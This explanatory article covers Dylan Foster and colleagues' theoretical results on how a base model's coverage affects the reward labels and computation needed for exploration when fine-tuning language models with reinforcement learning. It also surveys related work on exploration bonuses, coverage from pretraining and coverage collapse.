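# Dylan J. Foster on what a base model contributes to exploration in reinforcement learning

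## What does the paper ask, and how does it measure the cost of exploration?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output, a scorer gives it a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Developers use it to fine-tune large language models, which have already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The model they start from, called the base model, may have only been pretrained, or it may also have had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Exploration is the search for good responses that the model does not yet produce reliably.

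In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) asked how much the base model affects the number of reward labels and the amount of computation this search requires. They found that good coverage, meaning that the base model gives good responses a reasonable probability, is necessary for keeping computation low, at least in the worst case, but not for learning from few reward labels.

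The three authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in March 2025 and published it in the proceedings of that summer's Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). A Microsoft Research staff profile, *Dylan Foster*, lists Foster as a principal researcher interested in "algorithmic principles and fundamental limits", and the paper covers both. In the paper, "alignment" means fine-tuning a language model on reward, whether or not that reward is a good measure of what people value.

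### The learning problem

The theory treats a language model as a policy π, a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Prompts arrive at random. For each prompt, the learning algorithm may submit responses to a scorer, which may be a person, a program or a proof checker, and receive a number r(x, y) for each response. Each request for a score is called a reward query. Much of the earlier theory instead assumed that a person compares two responses and picks the better one. The same algorithms work with either kind of feedback with little change, though the known guarantees for comparisons require more labels when rewards span a wide range.

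High reward is not the only aim. Practitioners usually also want the trained policy to stay fairly close to the base model, π_ref, so they maximize

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here J(π) is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second term regularizes the policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses from the trained policy. The divergence is zero when the trained policy matches the base model and grows as the trained policy puts weight on responses that are rare under the base model. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily. An algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, its final policy has a J_β within a small ε of the best achievable value.

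The best policy has a simple formula, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls an exponential tilt:

π*_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. As Kang points out, the formula only reweights responses that the base model can already produce. A response with probability zero stays at zero. The interesting cases are therefore those in which the good response is possible but very rare.

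Passive exploration scores whatever the current policy produces, while active exploration deliberately chooses responses whose rewards would be informative. If a model keeps attempting a theorem with minor variants of one failed argument, a passive method scores every variant, while an active one would save its queries for a different kind of attempt. Speaking about reinforcement learning in general on Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2024), Foster said that current algorithms "do not actually explore very deliberately" and arguably need far more experience than a person would.

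Few scores can only suffice if the score of one response carries information about others. Foster and colleagues get this from an assumption about the policies. Every response has a fixed list of d numbers, its features φ(x, y), and the linear softmax policies are those of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where θ is a list of d adjustable weights and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of each weight times its feature. Setting θ to zero gives back the base model. The authors assume that the best regularized policy belongs to this class, with some unknown weights θ*. Putting the two formulas side by side, one sees that the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt must equal ⟨θ*, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩. If the scores had no noise, d well-chosen pairs would determine θ*, and with it the relative reward of every response, including those that nobody has ever scored.

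The linear softmax assumption leaves out feature learning: it models training that changes only the weights on fixed features, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network also changes its internal representations. This matters more for the paper's algorithms than for its impossibility results. A method that worked for policies in general would have to work in this simple case, so the impossibility results apply to it too. But an algorithm built around fixed features may not transfer to a real network at all.

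### Counting scores and samples separately

A response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 different values. No algorithm can go through such a list looking for promising features. In the framework of Foster and colleagues, an algorithm can reach responses only by sampling them, and it knows the features only of responses that it has already sampled. Each draw is a sampling query, and the authors consider two versions:

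- With the strong sampling oracle, the algorithm names a prompt and any weights θ, and receives a response from π_θ along with its features.
- With the weak sampling oracle, the algorithm names only a prompt, and the response comes from the base model.

The strong oracle counts a single draw from the policy π_θ as one query, even though π_θ may concentrate on responses that the base model almost never gives, and such a draw could take a lot of computation in practice. An impossibility result is more convincing under the strong oracle, because it shows that the task stays hard even with this extra help. The weak oracle is the better choice for an algorithm, because it only requires running the base model.

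T_data is the total number of reward queries, and T_comp is the total number of sampling queries. They are counted separately because the two kinds of query can take very different amounts of effort. Scoring a response may take an hour of an expert's time, while drawing one takes a single run of a model, and the algorithm can discard it without scoring it. An algorithm that draws 1,000 responses and has two of them scored adds 1,000 to T_comp and only 2 to T_data. Passive exploration scores every response it draws, so the two counts rise together.

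T_comp is a somewhat imperfect proxy for computation. Every draw takes at least one step, so the running time is at least T_comp, but it can be much higher if the calculations between draws are hard.

### The coverage coefficient

The authors measure the quality of the base model with the coverage coefficient,

C_cov = the largest value of π*_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses.

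If C_cov is 50, some response is 50 times as likely under the best regularized policy as under the base model, and no response has a higher ratio. A low value means good coverage. Someone who already knew the rewards could imitate one draw from the best policy by filtering roughly C_cov draws from the base model.

If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the tilt multiplies the weight of every correct response by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones unchanged. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,026. For a base model that is correct with probability 0.001, the correct responses then have total weight 0.001 × 22,026 ≈ 22.03, against 0.999 for the wrong ones, so the best policy succeeds 22.03/23.03 ≈ 96% of the time. Dividing this success rate by the base model's 0.001 gives a C_cov of about 957. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is only about 7.4, so the success rate is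 about 0.7% and C_cov is about 7.

| β | exp(1/β) | Success rate of the best regularized policy | C_cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 129 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 957 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 1,000 |

The success rate climbs steeply as β falls because the penalty shrinks relative to the gain in reward. Moving all of the probability onto correct responses incurs a penalty of β · ln(1,000), or about 6.9β. At β = 0.1 this is 0.69, less than the gain in reward of almost 1. At β = 0.5 it is about 3.5, which exceeds the gain, so the best policy stays close to the base model.

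So C_cov depends on both the base model and how far the target may move from it. At β = 0.5, it is only 7 for a base model that fails 999 times in 1,000, because the target is nearly as bad. C_cov is also a maximum over prompts, so if a base model does well on almost every prompt but succeeds only once in a million tries on one of them, its coefficient is close to a million for small β.

If rewards for a prompt differ by at most R_max, then C_cov never exceeds exp(R_max/β), however poor the base model is. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) state the same fact in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* for rewards between 0 and 1, writing η for 1/β: no candidate for the best policy can make a response more than exp(η) times as likely as the base model does. In the table, this ceiling limits C_cov at β = 0.5. At β = 0.05 the ceiling is too high to matter, and the success rate sets the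 limit instead, since nothing can be more than 1,000 times as likely as an event of probability 0.001.

### What theory had established before the paper

The standard passive method in this literature is Online DPO (direct preference optimization). It relies on a rearrangement of the tilt formula, in which the reward equals β · log(π*_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) up to a constant for each prompt. One can therefore fit a policy directly and use it as its own model of the reward. With numerical scores and linear softmax policies, the algorithm starts each round by fitting θ by least squares, matching ⟨θ, φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)⟩ to the observed reward differences. It then draws two responses from π_θ, has them scored, and adds them to the data for the next fit.

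In the example above, the first several hundred responses will probably all be wrong. Every reward difference is then zero, so θ = 0 fits the data perfectly and the next policy can be the base model again. In the worst case, Online DPO needs about min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)} reward queries. The second term is an upper bound on the first, so the number of queries grows as coverage gets worse.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) had proved a version of this failure with comparisons as feedback and only two possible responses. For small enough β, there is a base model for which, with constant probability, every policy that Online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a J_β at least 1/8 below the best. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The algorithm may never try the better response because the base model gives it so little probability.

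Wu and colleagues later proved that, for a passive method that follows its current estimates, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only logarithmically in T. But their bound includes a factor of exp(η), which is again about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In their simulations, which had six possible responses, passive sampling did only slightly worse than active methods. They ran these at η = 1, where the factor is below 3. The result supports passive sampling in long runs with a strong penalty, but gives little reason to expect it to work well when β is small and the good response is rare.

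Xie and colleagues proposed an active alternative, XPO, which adds one term to the Online DPO objective. The term rewards a policy for giving low probability to responses sampled from the base model, which shifts probability towards responses that the data provide little information about. This implements optimism, the principle of acting as if uncertain options were good. Trying such an option either yields a high reward or shows that it was worse than it seemed. For linear softmax policies with numerical scores, XPO needs about d²/ε² reward queries, regardless of coverage.

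This is not always an improvement. With d = 10 features and a target gap of ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 10,000, well above the 957 in the worked example, though the comparison is rough because both figures ignore constants. XPO has the advantage when good responses are far rarer. If the base model succeeds once in a billion tries and β is 0.04, C_cov is about 986 million, while the figure for XPO is still 10,000.

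Xie and colleagues also tried XPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters. After three rounds of training, the model scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2, compared with 24.9. They caution that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gaps are weak evidence that the bonus helps in practice.

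The larger difficulty was computational. XPO's extra term makes the objective non-convex even for linear softmax policies, so standard optimization methods aren't guaranteed to find its minimum, and Xie and colleagues expected the problem to get harder as β shrinks. Nobody knew an efficient way to solve it, and Foster and colleagues later proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method exists in general. A base model with good coverage doesn't reduce XPO's computation, because XPO uses π_ref only to define the penalty and to supply one response in each pair.

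## What does the paper prove that no algorithm can do?

Foster and colleagues prove two impossibility results. Their coverage bound applies to every algorithm in the sampling framework. Any such algorithm that learns from few scores must draw roughly C_cov responses in the worst case. Their result on proper exploration applies to algorithms that explore only by training a policy and scoring what it produces. Under a standard assumption, no such algorithm can keep both the number of scores and the running time low, even if the running time is allowed to grow with exp(1/β).

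### The coverage bound

The coverage bound (Theorem 2.1) concerns algorithms that work on every problem with rewards between 0 and 1, weights θ of length at most 1, a coverage coefficient of at most C* and at most |Y| possible responses. For any such algorithm, either T_data is at least |Y|/8, or T_comp is at least of order

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}.

Nobody can score an eighth of all possible texts, so in practice the bound applies to the number of draws. It holds even with the strong oracle.

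The proof uses a family of problems with a single prompt and a single rewarded response:

- The base model gives a "null" response with probability 1 − ε_ref and the rewarded response y* with probability ε_ref. It never gives any of the others, which serve as decoys against blind guessing.
- The features of y* form a random direction θ* of length 1. Every other response has features of zero.
- The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else.
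- ε_ref is the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)).

The algorithm is given the list of possible responses, but not y* or θ*. Moving all of the probability onto y* incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/ε_ref). The problem is still worth solving because ε_ref is at least exp(−1/(2β)), which limits this penalty to 1/2.

Take β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and C* = 10,000. Then exp(−1/(2β)) is about 0.000045, so ε_ref is 0.0001. The best regularized policy gives y* more than 99.99% of the time, and its value is

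β · ln(1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · exp(1/β)) ≈ 0.54,

which is a reward of almost 1 minus a penalty of about 0.46. The base model's value is 0.0001, so an algorithm that never finds y* falls short by about 0.54.

With the strong oracle, the algorithm could try to find y* by sampling from π_θ for a well-chosen θ. This multiplies the odds of y* by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), so how much it helps depends on the alignment ⟨θ, θ*⟩.

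| Alignment ⟨θ, θ*⟩ | Chance that a draw from π_θ is y* | Chance that a random direction is at least this well aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.011 | 0.012% | about 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.027% | below 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.54% | below 10^−69 |
| 0.46 | about 50% | below 10^−367 |

In 8,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a guess at θ barely changes the odds. The algorithm also can't improve its guess step by step, because a null response looks the same whether θ was nearly right or completely wrong. It can only draw from the base model until y* turns up, which takes 1/ε_ref = 10,000 draws on average. The features of y* are θ* itself, so a single label is enough to confirm the reward, and nearly all of the effort goes into sampling.

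In the formula, exp(β²d/2) reflects the difficulty of guessing the direction. Here it equals exp(1/(2β)), about 22,026, so C* is the smallest term and the bound is of order 10,000 draws. In general, the guessing term is never the smallest once d is at least 1/β³, which is exactly 8,000 in this example.

### Why no cleverer search helps

To cover every possible algorithm, Foster and colleagues compare a real run with an imaginary one in which the oracle returns only null responses and scores of 0. The final policy of the imaginary run cannot depend on y* or θ*, so it can give y* a substantial probability only by luck. They show that this policy comes within 1/4 of the best value at most half of the time.

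They then restore the true answers one at a time. Restoring an answer makes a difference only if the true answer is not null. As long as all previous answers have been null, the algorithm's next query can't depend on y* or θ* either. If the query asks for a sample, the chance of a non-null answer is therefore at most of order ε_ref + exp(−β²d/2). If it asks for a score, the chance is at most 1/(|Y| − 1). Adding these up gives

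P(success) ≤ 1/2 + O(ε_ref + exp(−β²d/2)) · T_comp + T_data/(|Y| − 1).

An algorithm that succeeds at least three quarters of the time must use many draws or many scores, which makes one of the last two terms large.

The theorem doesn't specify the constant. In the example, if the set of possible responses is very large, working out the constants shows that any algorithm needs at least about 2,400 draws to succeed three quarters of the time. Plain sampling from the base model needs about 13,900 draws to find y* that often, so the number the best possible algorithm needs is somewhere between the two.

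### How far the coverage bound reaches

Foster and colleagues summarize the bound as having a ceiling of exp(R_max/β), but for rewards with a range of 1, the theorem's ceiling is only the square root of that, exp(1/(2β)). At β = 0.05, C_cov can be as high as 485 million, but the number of draws the theorem proves necessary stops growing once it reaches the order of 22,000. When C_cov is larger than that, the theorem still shows that learning takes many draws, but not that it takes C_cov of them.

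The bound is also a worst-case statement, and in the hard problem only one response carries any information. If the base model's common responses instead had features pointing in all d directions, scoring a modest number of them would reveal θ*. The strong oracle could then produce y* in a single draw, however rare it was under the base model, while an algorithm that can only run the base model would still have to wait for y* to appear. Real tasks probably lie between these two extremes, since people can often learn something from a failed proof about which proofs might work.

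Another restriction is that the oracle reveals a response's features only after the algorithm samples that response. The hard problem depends on this, because otherwise the algorithm could look for the one response with non-zero features. The oracle also does not provide log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a policy assigns to its responses. Foster and colleagues say this simplifies their lower bounds, and that a similar bound may be harder to prove for algorithms that receive log-probabilities, since these can carry more information than the features.

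For the hard problem above, they carry a great deal more. The probability of the null response under π_θ is

(1 − ε_ref) / (1 − ε_ref + ε_ref · exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β)),

so anyone who can read this number exactly can solve for ⟨θ, θ*⟩. One query along each of the d coordinates then gives all of θ*, without y* ever having appeared. This takes roughly d queries, and d need only be about 1/β³ for the theorem to have its full force. At β = 0.02, that means about 125,000 queries, whereas exp(1/(2β)) is about 72 billion.

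People who train a language model can normally read its log-probabilities, so this is a gap in the strong-oracle result. A different hard problem might close it. The gap doesn't arise when the algorithm may sample only from the base model. The null response then has probability 1 − ε_ref whatever θ* is, so its log-probability doesn't help the algorithm decide where to look, and about 1/ε_ref draws are still necessary.

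### Exploring only through the training loss

The coverage bound does not rule out an algorithm that needs few scores and about C_cov draws. For linear softmax policies, the result on proper exploration (Theorem 4.1) shows that keeping the usual training loop and designing a better loss, as XPO does with its bonus for optimism, cannot produce such an algorithm.

An algorithm explores properly if every response it submits for scoring is a direct draw from some policy π_θ in the class. It may choose a new θ for every response, using everything it has seen so far. Any method that picks its next policy by minimizing a loss over the class and then scores that policy's responses explores properly, whatever the loss, because the loss only determines θ. Online DPO and XPO are both such methods. XPO draws the second response in each pair from the base model, but the base model is also in the class,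 as π_θ with θ = 0.

Exploration is improper when the algorithm chooses which of its samples to submit for scoring. If it draws 1,000 responses and submits only the one with the most unusual features, that response generally doesn't follow the distribution of any π_θ. SpannerSampling, an algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, explores improperly. It needs few scores, and its computation stays low when the base model has good coverage.

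Theorem 4.1 states that, for rewards with a range of 1, no proper algorithm can do both of the following:

- keep T_data polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure;
- keep T_comp and the running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The time limit is long enough for the algorithm to sample the base model until good responses appear, since C_cov never exceeds exp(1/β) here. Online DPO runs quickly in each round but can need exponentially many scores in 1/β, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

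Unlike the coverage bound, this result depends on an unproved assumption, the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, but complexity theorists use it widely. An earlier impossibility result for reinforcement learning, in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023), also depends on it.

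### Turning a logic problem into a reward problem

The proof shows that a proper algorithm of the kind the theorem rules out would also solve a logic problem called Max-k-DNF much faster than the hypothesis allows. An instance of Max-k-DNF has true/false variables and a list of m clauses. Each clause requires particular values for up to k of the variables, and an assignment satisfies the clause only if it matches all of those values. The task is to find the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For example, take the clauses "A and not B", "C and not B" and "B and C". Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies the first two. No assignment satisfies all three, because the first two require B to be false and the third requires it to be true.

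Foster and colleagues turn each clause into a response with one feature per variable. The feature is 1/k if the clause requires the variable to be true, −1/k if it requires the variable to be false, and 0 if it doesn't mention the variable. With k = 2 and three variables A, B and C, the clause "A and not B" has features (1/2, −1/2, 0). They also add a null response whose features are all zero. The base model gives the null response with probability 1 − exp(−1/β) and divides the remaining exp(−1/β) equally among the other responses.

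The weights θ range from −1 to 1, and their signs represent a truth assignment. Setting A and C to true and B to false gives θ = (1, −1, 1), which scores "A and not B" as 1 and "B and C" as 0. The hidden θ* is an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and the reward is ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩.

When θ meets all of a clause's demands, the tilt multiplies the clause's weight by exp(1/β), which cancels the base model's factor of exp(−1/β) and leaves a weight of 1/m. If θ fails to meet any one of the demands, the weight is at most exp(−1/(kβ))/m, which is tiny for small β. The probability that π_θ gives a clause response therefore matches the fraction of clauses that the signs of θ satisfy, up to a factor of two and a negligible remainder. Finding a policy that often avoids the null response thus amounts to finding an assignment that satisfies many clauses.

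To solve the logic problem, one runs the supposed learning algorithm on this reward problem. There is an obstacle, since computing the rewards requires θ*, which is the unknown solution. Foster and colleagues get around it by answering every reward query with 0. This is correct for the null response and can be wrong only when a clause response comes up. There are two possibilities:

- The exploration policies rarely produce clause responses. Then the false rewards probably never matter, so the algorithm works as promised, and its final policy must give clause responses often. The signs of its weights are a good assignment.
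- Some exploration policy produces clause responses with probability above 1/(4 · T_data). The rewards may then be wrong, but this policy is some π_θ, and the signs of θ already satisfy a noticeable share of the clauses.

The second case requires proper exploration, which guarantees that there is a θ to read off. The share of satisfied clauses shrinks as the number of scores, T_data, grows, so Foster and colleagues need the logic problem to be hard even to approximate. They prove that, under the hypothesis, no fast algorithm can distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1/d of the clauses from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 1/d^c, for any fixed c > 1. This gap is wide enough for the argument to hold for any polynomial number of scores, but not for an exponential number.

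The reduction also shows that an improper algorithm gains by choosing which responses to score. Both kinds of algorithm can sample the base model about exp(1/β) times and see a clause response. An improper algorithm can then submit that response for scoring, and enough of these scores reveal how θ* treats each variable that matters. A proper algorithm has to make a fresh draw for each score, which is almost certainly null again.

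### What follows for XPO, and what remains possible

XPO explores properly and needs few scores, so if the hypothesis holds, no implementation of it can run in polynomial time on all linear softmax problems. Xie and colleagues had noted that the XPO objective becomes convex when β is large compared with the range of rewards. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because β shrinks in the hard problems as d grows. Gradient descent on the XPO objective may still work well on particular language models, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee that covers every case.

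In some respects this result is stronger than the coverage bound. It still holds if the algorithm sees the log-probabilities of its samples, and it restricts only the policies used to explore, not the final policy. Allowing a final policy outside the linear softmax class wouldn't make the learning problem easier, because one could draw responses from that policy and efficiently fit a linear softmax policy to imitate them, without any further scores.

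The impossibility result depends on the requirement that the algorithm use few scores. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later gave an efficiency guarantee for a simplified form of PPO, a widely used fine-tuning method, but the number of scored responses it uses grows as the base model's coverage gets worse.

The hardness also depends on the policy class. If the class also contained the base model with its null response removed, drawing from that policy would count as proper exploration, and the hard problem would become easy because every score would concern a clause. Foster and colleagues leave open whether training could, for instance through a different form of regularization, produce another kind of policy that makes efficient exploration possible more generally.

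## What does the theory say about fine-tuning real language models?

The coverage coefficient C_cov depends on the best regularized policy, which nobody knows for a real language model, so later work mostly uses other measures. The measures can disagree sharply, for example when a base model answers 99% of prompts correctly half the time and the remaining 1% only once in a million tries, with one correct response per prompt.

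| Measure | Definition | Value for this base model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient, C_cov | Largest ratio between a response's probability under the best regularized policy and under the base model | About 1 million (at β = 0.05) |
| Response coverage, C_base | Average over prompts of one divided by the chance of an optimal response | About 10,000 |
| Coverage profile, Cov_100 | Share of the best policy's responses that it gives at least 100 times as often as the base model does | About 1% |
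| pass@100 | Share of prompts for which at least one of 100 responses is correct | About 99% |

Good coverage means a high pass@100 and low values of C_cov, C_base and Cov_100. The hard prompts account for nearly all of C_cov and C_base but barely affect Cov_100 and pass@100.

### A practical exploration bonus

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tried deliberate exploration on real language models and measured the results with pass@k and related counts. They describe their method, RepExp, as a "simplified, practical adaptation" of SpannerSampling, the algorithm from the theory paper.

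RepExp takes its features from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally at each token. It averages the last layer's hidden states over a response and compresses the result into a shorter list h. If the responses chosen so far have features h_1, …, h_n, the bonus for a new response is

hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + h_1h_1ᵀ + … + h_nh_nᵀ

and λ is a positive constant. Suppose that h has only two entries, λ = 1, and RepExp has chosen one response, with features (3, 0). A second response with features (3, 0) gets a bonus of 9/10 = 0.9, while one with features (0, 3) gets 9. The formula comes from linear regression, where it indicates how uncertain a prediction at h still is.

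In the inference-time experiments, the model's weights stay fixed. RepExp starts with a pool of usually 6,400 responses to a question and picks one at random. It then repeatedly adds the response with the highest bonus, without seeing any scores. Tuyls and colleagues compared this with random picks from the same pool, counting how many responses a checker had to score before it found a correct one. Both methods use the same pool, so RepExp can reduce T_data but not T_comp.

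With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp made the checker over 50% more efficient on two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH), a number puzzle (Game-of-24) and a set of Python exercises (MBPP+). On the hardest Game-of-24 questions, the model Phi-4 needed a third as many scores. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative. RepExp also didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent responses look novel without being correct.

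RepExp's largest gain was in protein design, where it cut the average number of checks from 240.3 to 6.7. These checks used a structure-prediction model instead of laboratory tests, so it is unknown whether the reduction would carry over to the laboratory.

To avoid drawing a large pool, Tuyls and colleagues also tried adding a bonus to each token as the model wrote. On 200 hard MATH questions, this method solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when given few attempts per question, and more only after roughly 512 to 640 attempts.

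For post-training, they added the bonus to the reward in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of eight and compared RepExp with plain GRPO, the untrained model and Unlikeliness, a method that gives extra reward to improbable correct responses. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, RepExp needed 80 attempts to match the success rate GRPO reached with 256 (its pass@256). Across AIME, MATH and GSM8K, RepExp needed 19 to 80 attempts to match GRPO's pass@256, or 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer.

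The AIME result comes from only 30 problems, which Tuyls and colleagues also used to choose the checkpoint. RepExp did slightly worse than Unlikeliness on AIME with fewer than 64 attempts, and each RepExp training step on MATH took about 1.37 times as long as a GRPO step.

Unlike SpannerSampling, the training version scores every response it draws, so T_data and T_comp rise together, and it explores properly in the sense of Theorem 4.1. It also gives no bonus when all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, because Tuyls and colleagues found that the bonus hurt performance there. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight contains a correct response 0.8% of the time. The experiments therefore support exploration bonuses mainly for problems that the model already solves sometimes.

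### How pretraining produces coverage

Foster's theory takes the base model as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked why pretraining should produce good coverage at all. Their measure is the coverage profile,

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = the probability that π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

where π̂ is the pretrained model and y is a response drawn from a comparison policy π. If C_cov is below N, then Cov_N for the best regularized policy is zero. But Cov_N can also be small when C_cov is enormous, as long as the extreme ratios are rare.

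The profile is closely linked to Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. When a response is less than N times as likely under π as under π̂, filtering about N draws from π̂ is enough to imitate π on that response. Best-of-N may miss responses with higher ratios. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors in the number of draws, a low Cov_N is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for Best-of-N to do nearly as well as π. With right-or-wrong rewards, the success rate of Best-of-N is pass@N.

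Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which amounts to minimizing KL(π_D‖π̂), where π_D is the distribution of the training data. This divergence is the average of log(π_D/π̂) over the data, whereas Cov_N is the probability that the same quantity is at least log N. The average can be very large even when the probability is small. Suppose the data consist of zeros and ones, with ones appearing 0.1% of the time. A sample of 500 contains no ones about 61% of the time, and a model fitted to such a sample gives ones a probability of zero. Its KL divergence is infinite, but its Cov_N is only 0.1%. Chen and colleagues generalize this by proving that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage at a rate that doesn't get worse as the text gets longer, even though the KL divergence does.

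Coverage can also get worse as KL divergence falls. In a synthetic experiment, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data used one, chosen by a parity rule in 90% of the graphs and by the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but doing so was too hard for the models. KL divergence fell throughout training, while Cov_N first improved and then got worse as the models neglected the rarer rule.

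A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and gives probability q to the path from the common rule and 1 − q to the one from the rarer rule.

| | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_4 | 0% | 10% |
| pass@2 | 75% | 91% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The model with q = 0.9 has the better cross-entropy, and it does better with two attempts but worse with eight. In the actual experiment, KL divergence and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N.

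Neither quantity can be computed in general, because both depend on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. To choose between checkpoints, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares each checkpoint with every other, counting how often the other gives a piece of data at least N times the probability it does. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this picked better models for pass@N than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

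Chen and colleagues' theory assumes that the training data already contain good responses to the task at a reasonable rate, so it explains how a model inherits coverage but not how it could get coverage that the data lack. They prove the link between coverage and downstream success only for Best-of-N, and they say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

### Why good initial coverage is not enough

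A base model's coverage can disappear during training. Huang and colleagues measure response coverage by C_base, the average number of draws needed to see an optimal response. They analyze REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, and construct a problem with one prompt and C_base at most 6, so the base model draws an optimal response at least one time in six on average. Best-of-N would solve this problem with a handful of draws. Yet even with exact gradients, the number of steps REINFORCE needs to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

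The cause is what they call coverage collapse, in which the optimal response becomes exponentially rare even as the average reward rises. A small example shows how such a decline can begin:

| Response | Reward | Probability | Push from REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 2/12 | +0.026 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 9/12 | +0.044 |
| Poor | 0 | 1/12 | −0.070 |

REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.842 here. The second-best response's score rises more than the best response's because the second-best response is so common. After normalization, the probability of the best response falls slightly, even though the average reward rises.

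A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The policy can get within ε of the best reward only if the penalty's coefficient β is of order ε or smaller. In the constructed problem, a penalty this weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

Huang and colleagues show that resetting the reference fixes this. Training proceeds in stages, and each stage penalizes distance from the latest policy instead of the original base model. If every stage reached its optimum, the policy after t stages would be proportional to

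π_base(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β),

which is the tilt that a single stage would produce with a penalty of β/t. Twenty stages at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05. But with rewards between 0 and 1, each stage changes the relative weight of two responses by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, so the policy never has to move far at once.

For linear softmax policies, they prove that a simplified PPO with resets and no clipping needs on the order of C_base · B³/ε³ gradient steps, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the size of the features and weights. The number of samples is larger by a factor of about d. For most prompts, every policy during training is at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response.

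This does not contradict Theorem 4.1. The theorem only rules out fast proper algorithms that use few scores, and the simplified PPO scores every sample. In the theorem's hard problems, C_base is at least exp(1/β), or 485 million at β = 0.05, and the number of scores that Huang and colleagues allow grows at least as fast. Their algorithm is also designed for high reward alone, not for the best J_β, since the resets let it drift from the original base model.

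The guarantees cover fixed features and treat a whole response as a single choice. Current practice also differs from the analysis because developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, and some leave out the KL penalty.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that current methods mostly make a model more reliable at what its base model could already do. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) summarize the evidence from this line of work in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* as showing that training raises pass@1 but not pass@k once k is large enough, a pattern known as sharpening. Tuyls and colleagues found the same with plain GRPO, which beat the base model for small k but fell below it for large k.

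Such curves can cross when training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose it rises from 30% to 90% on one problem but falls from 2% to 0.1% on another. Average pass@1 then rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61% because the trained policy covers the second problem less well than the base model did. Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is possible.

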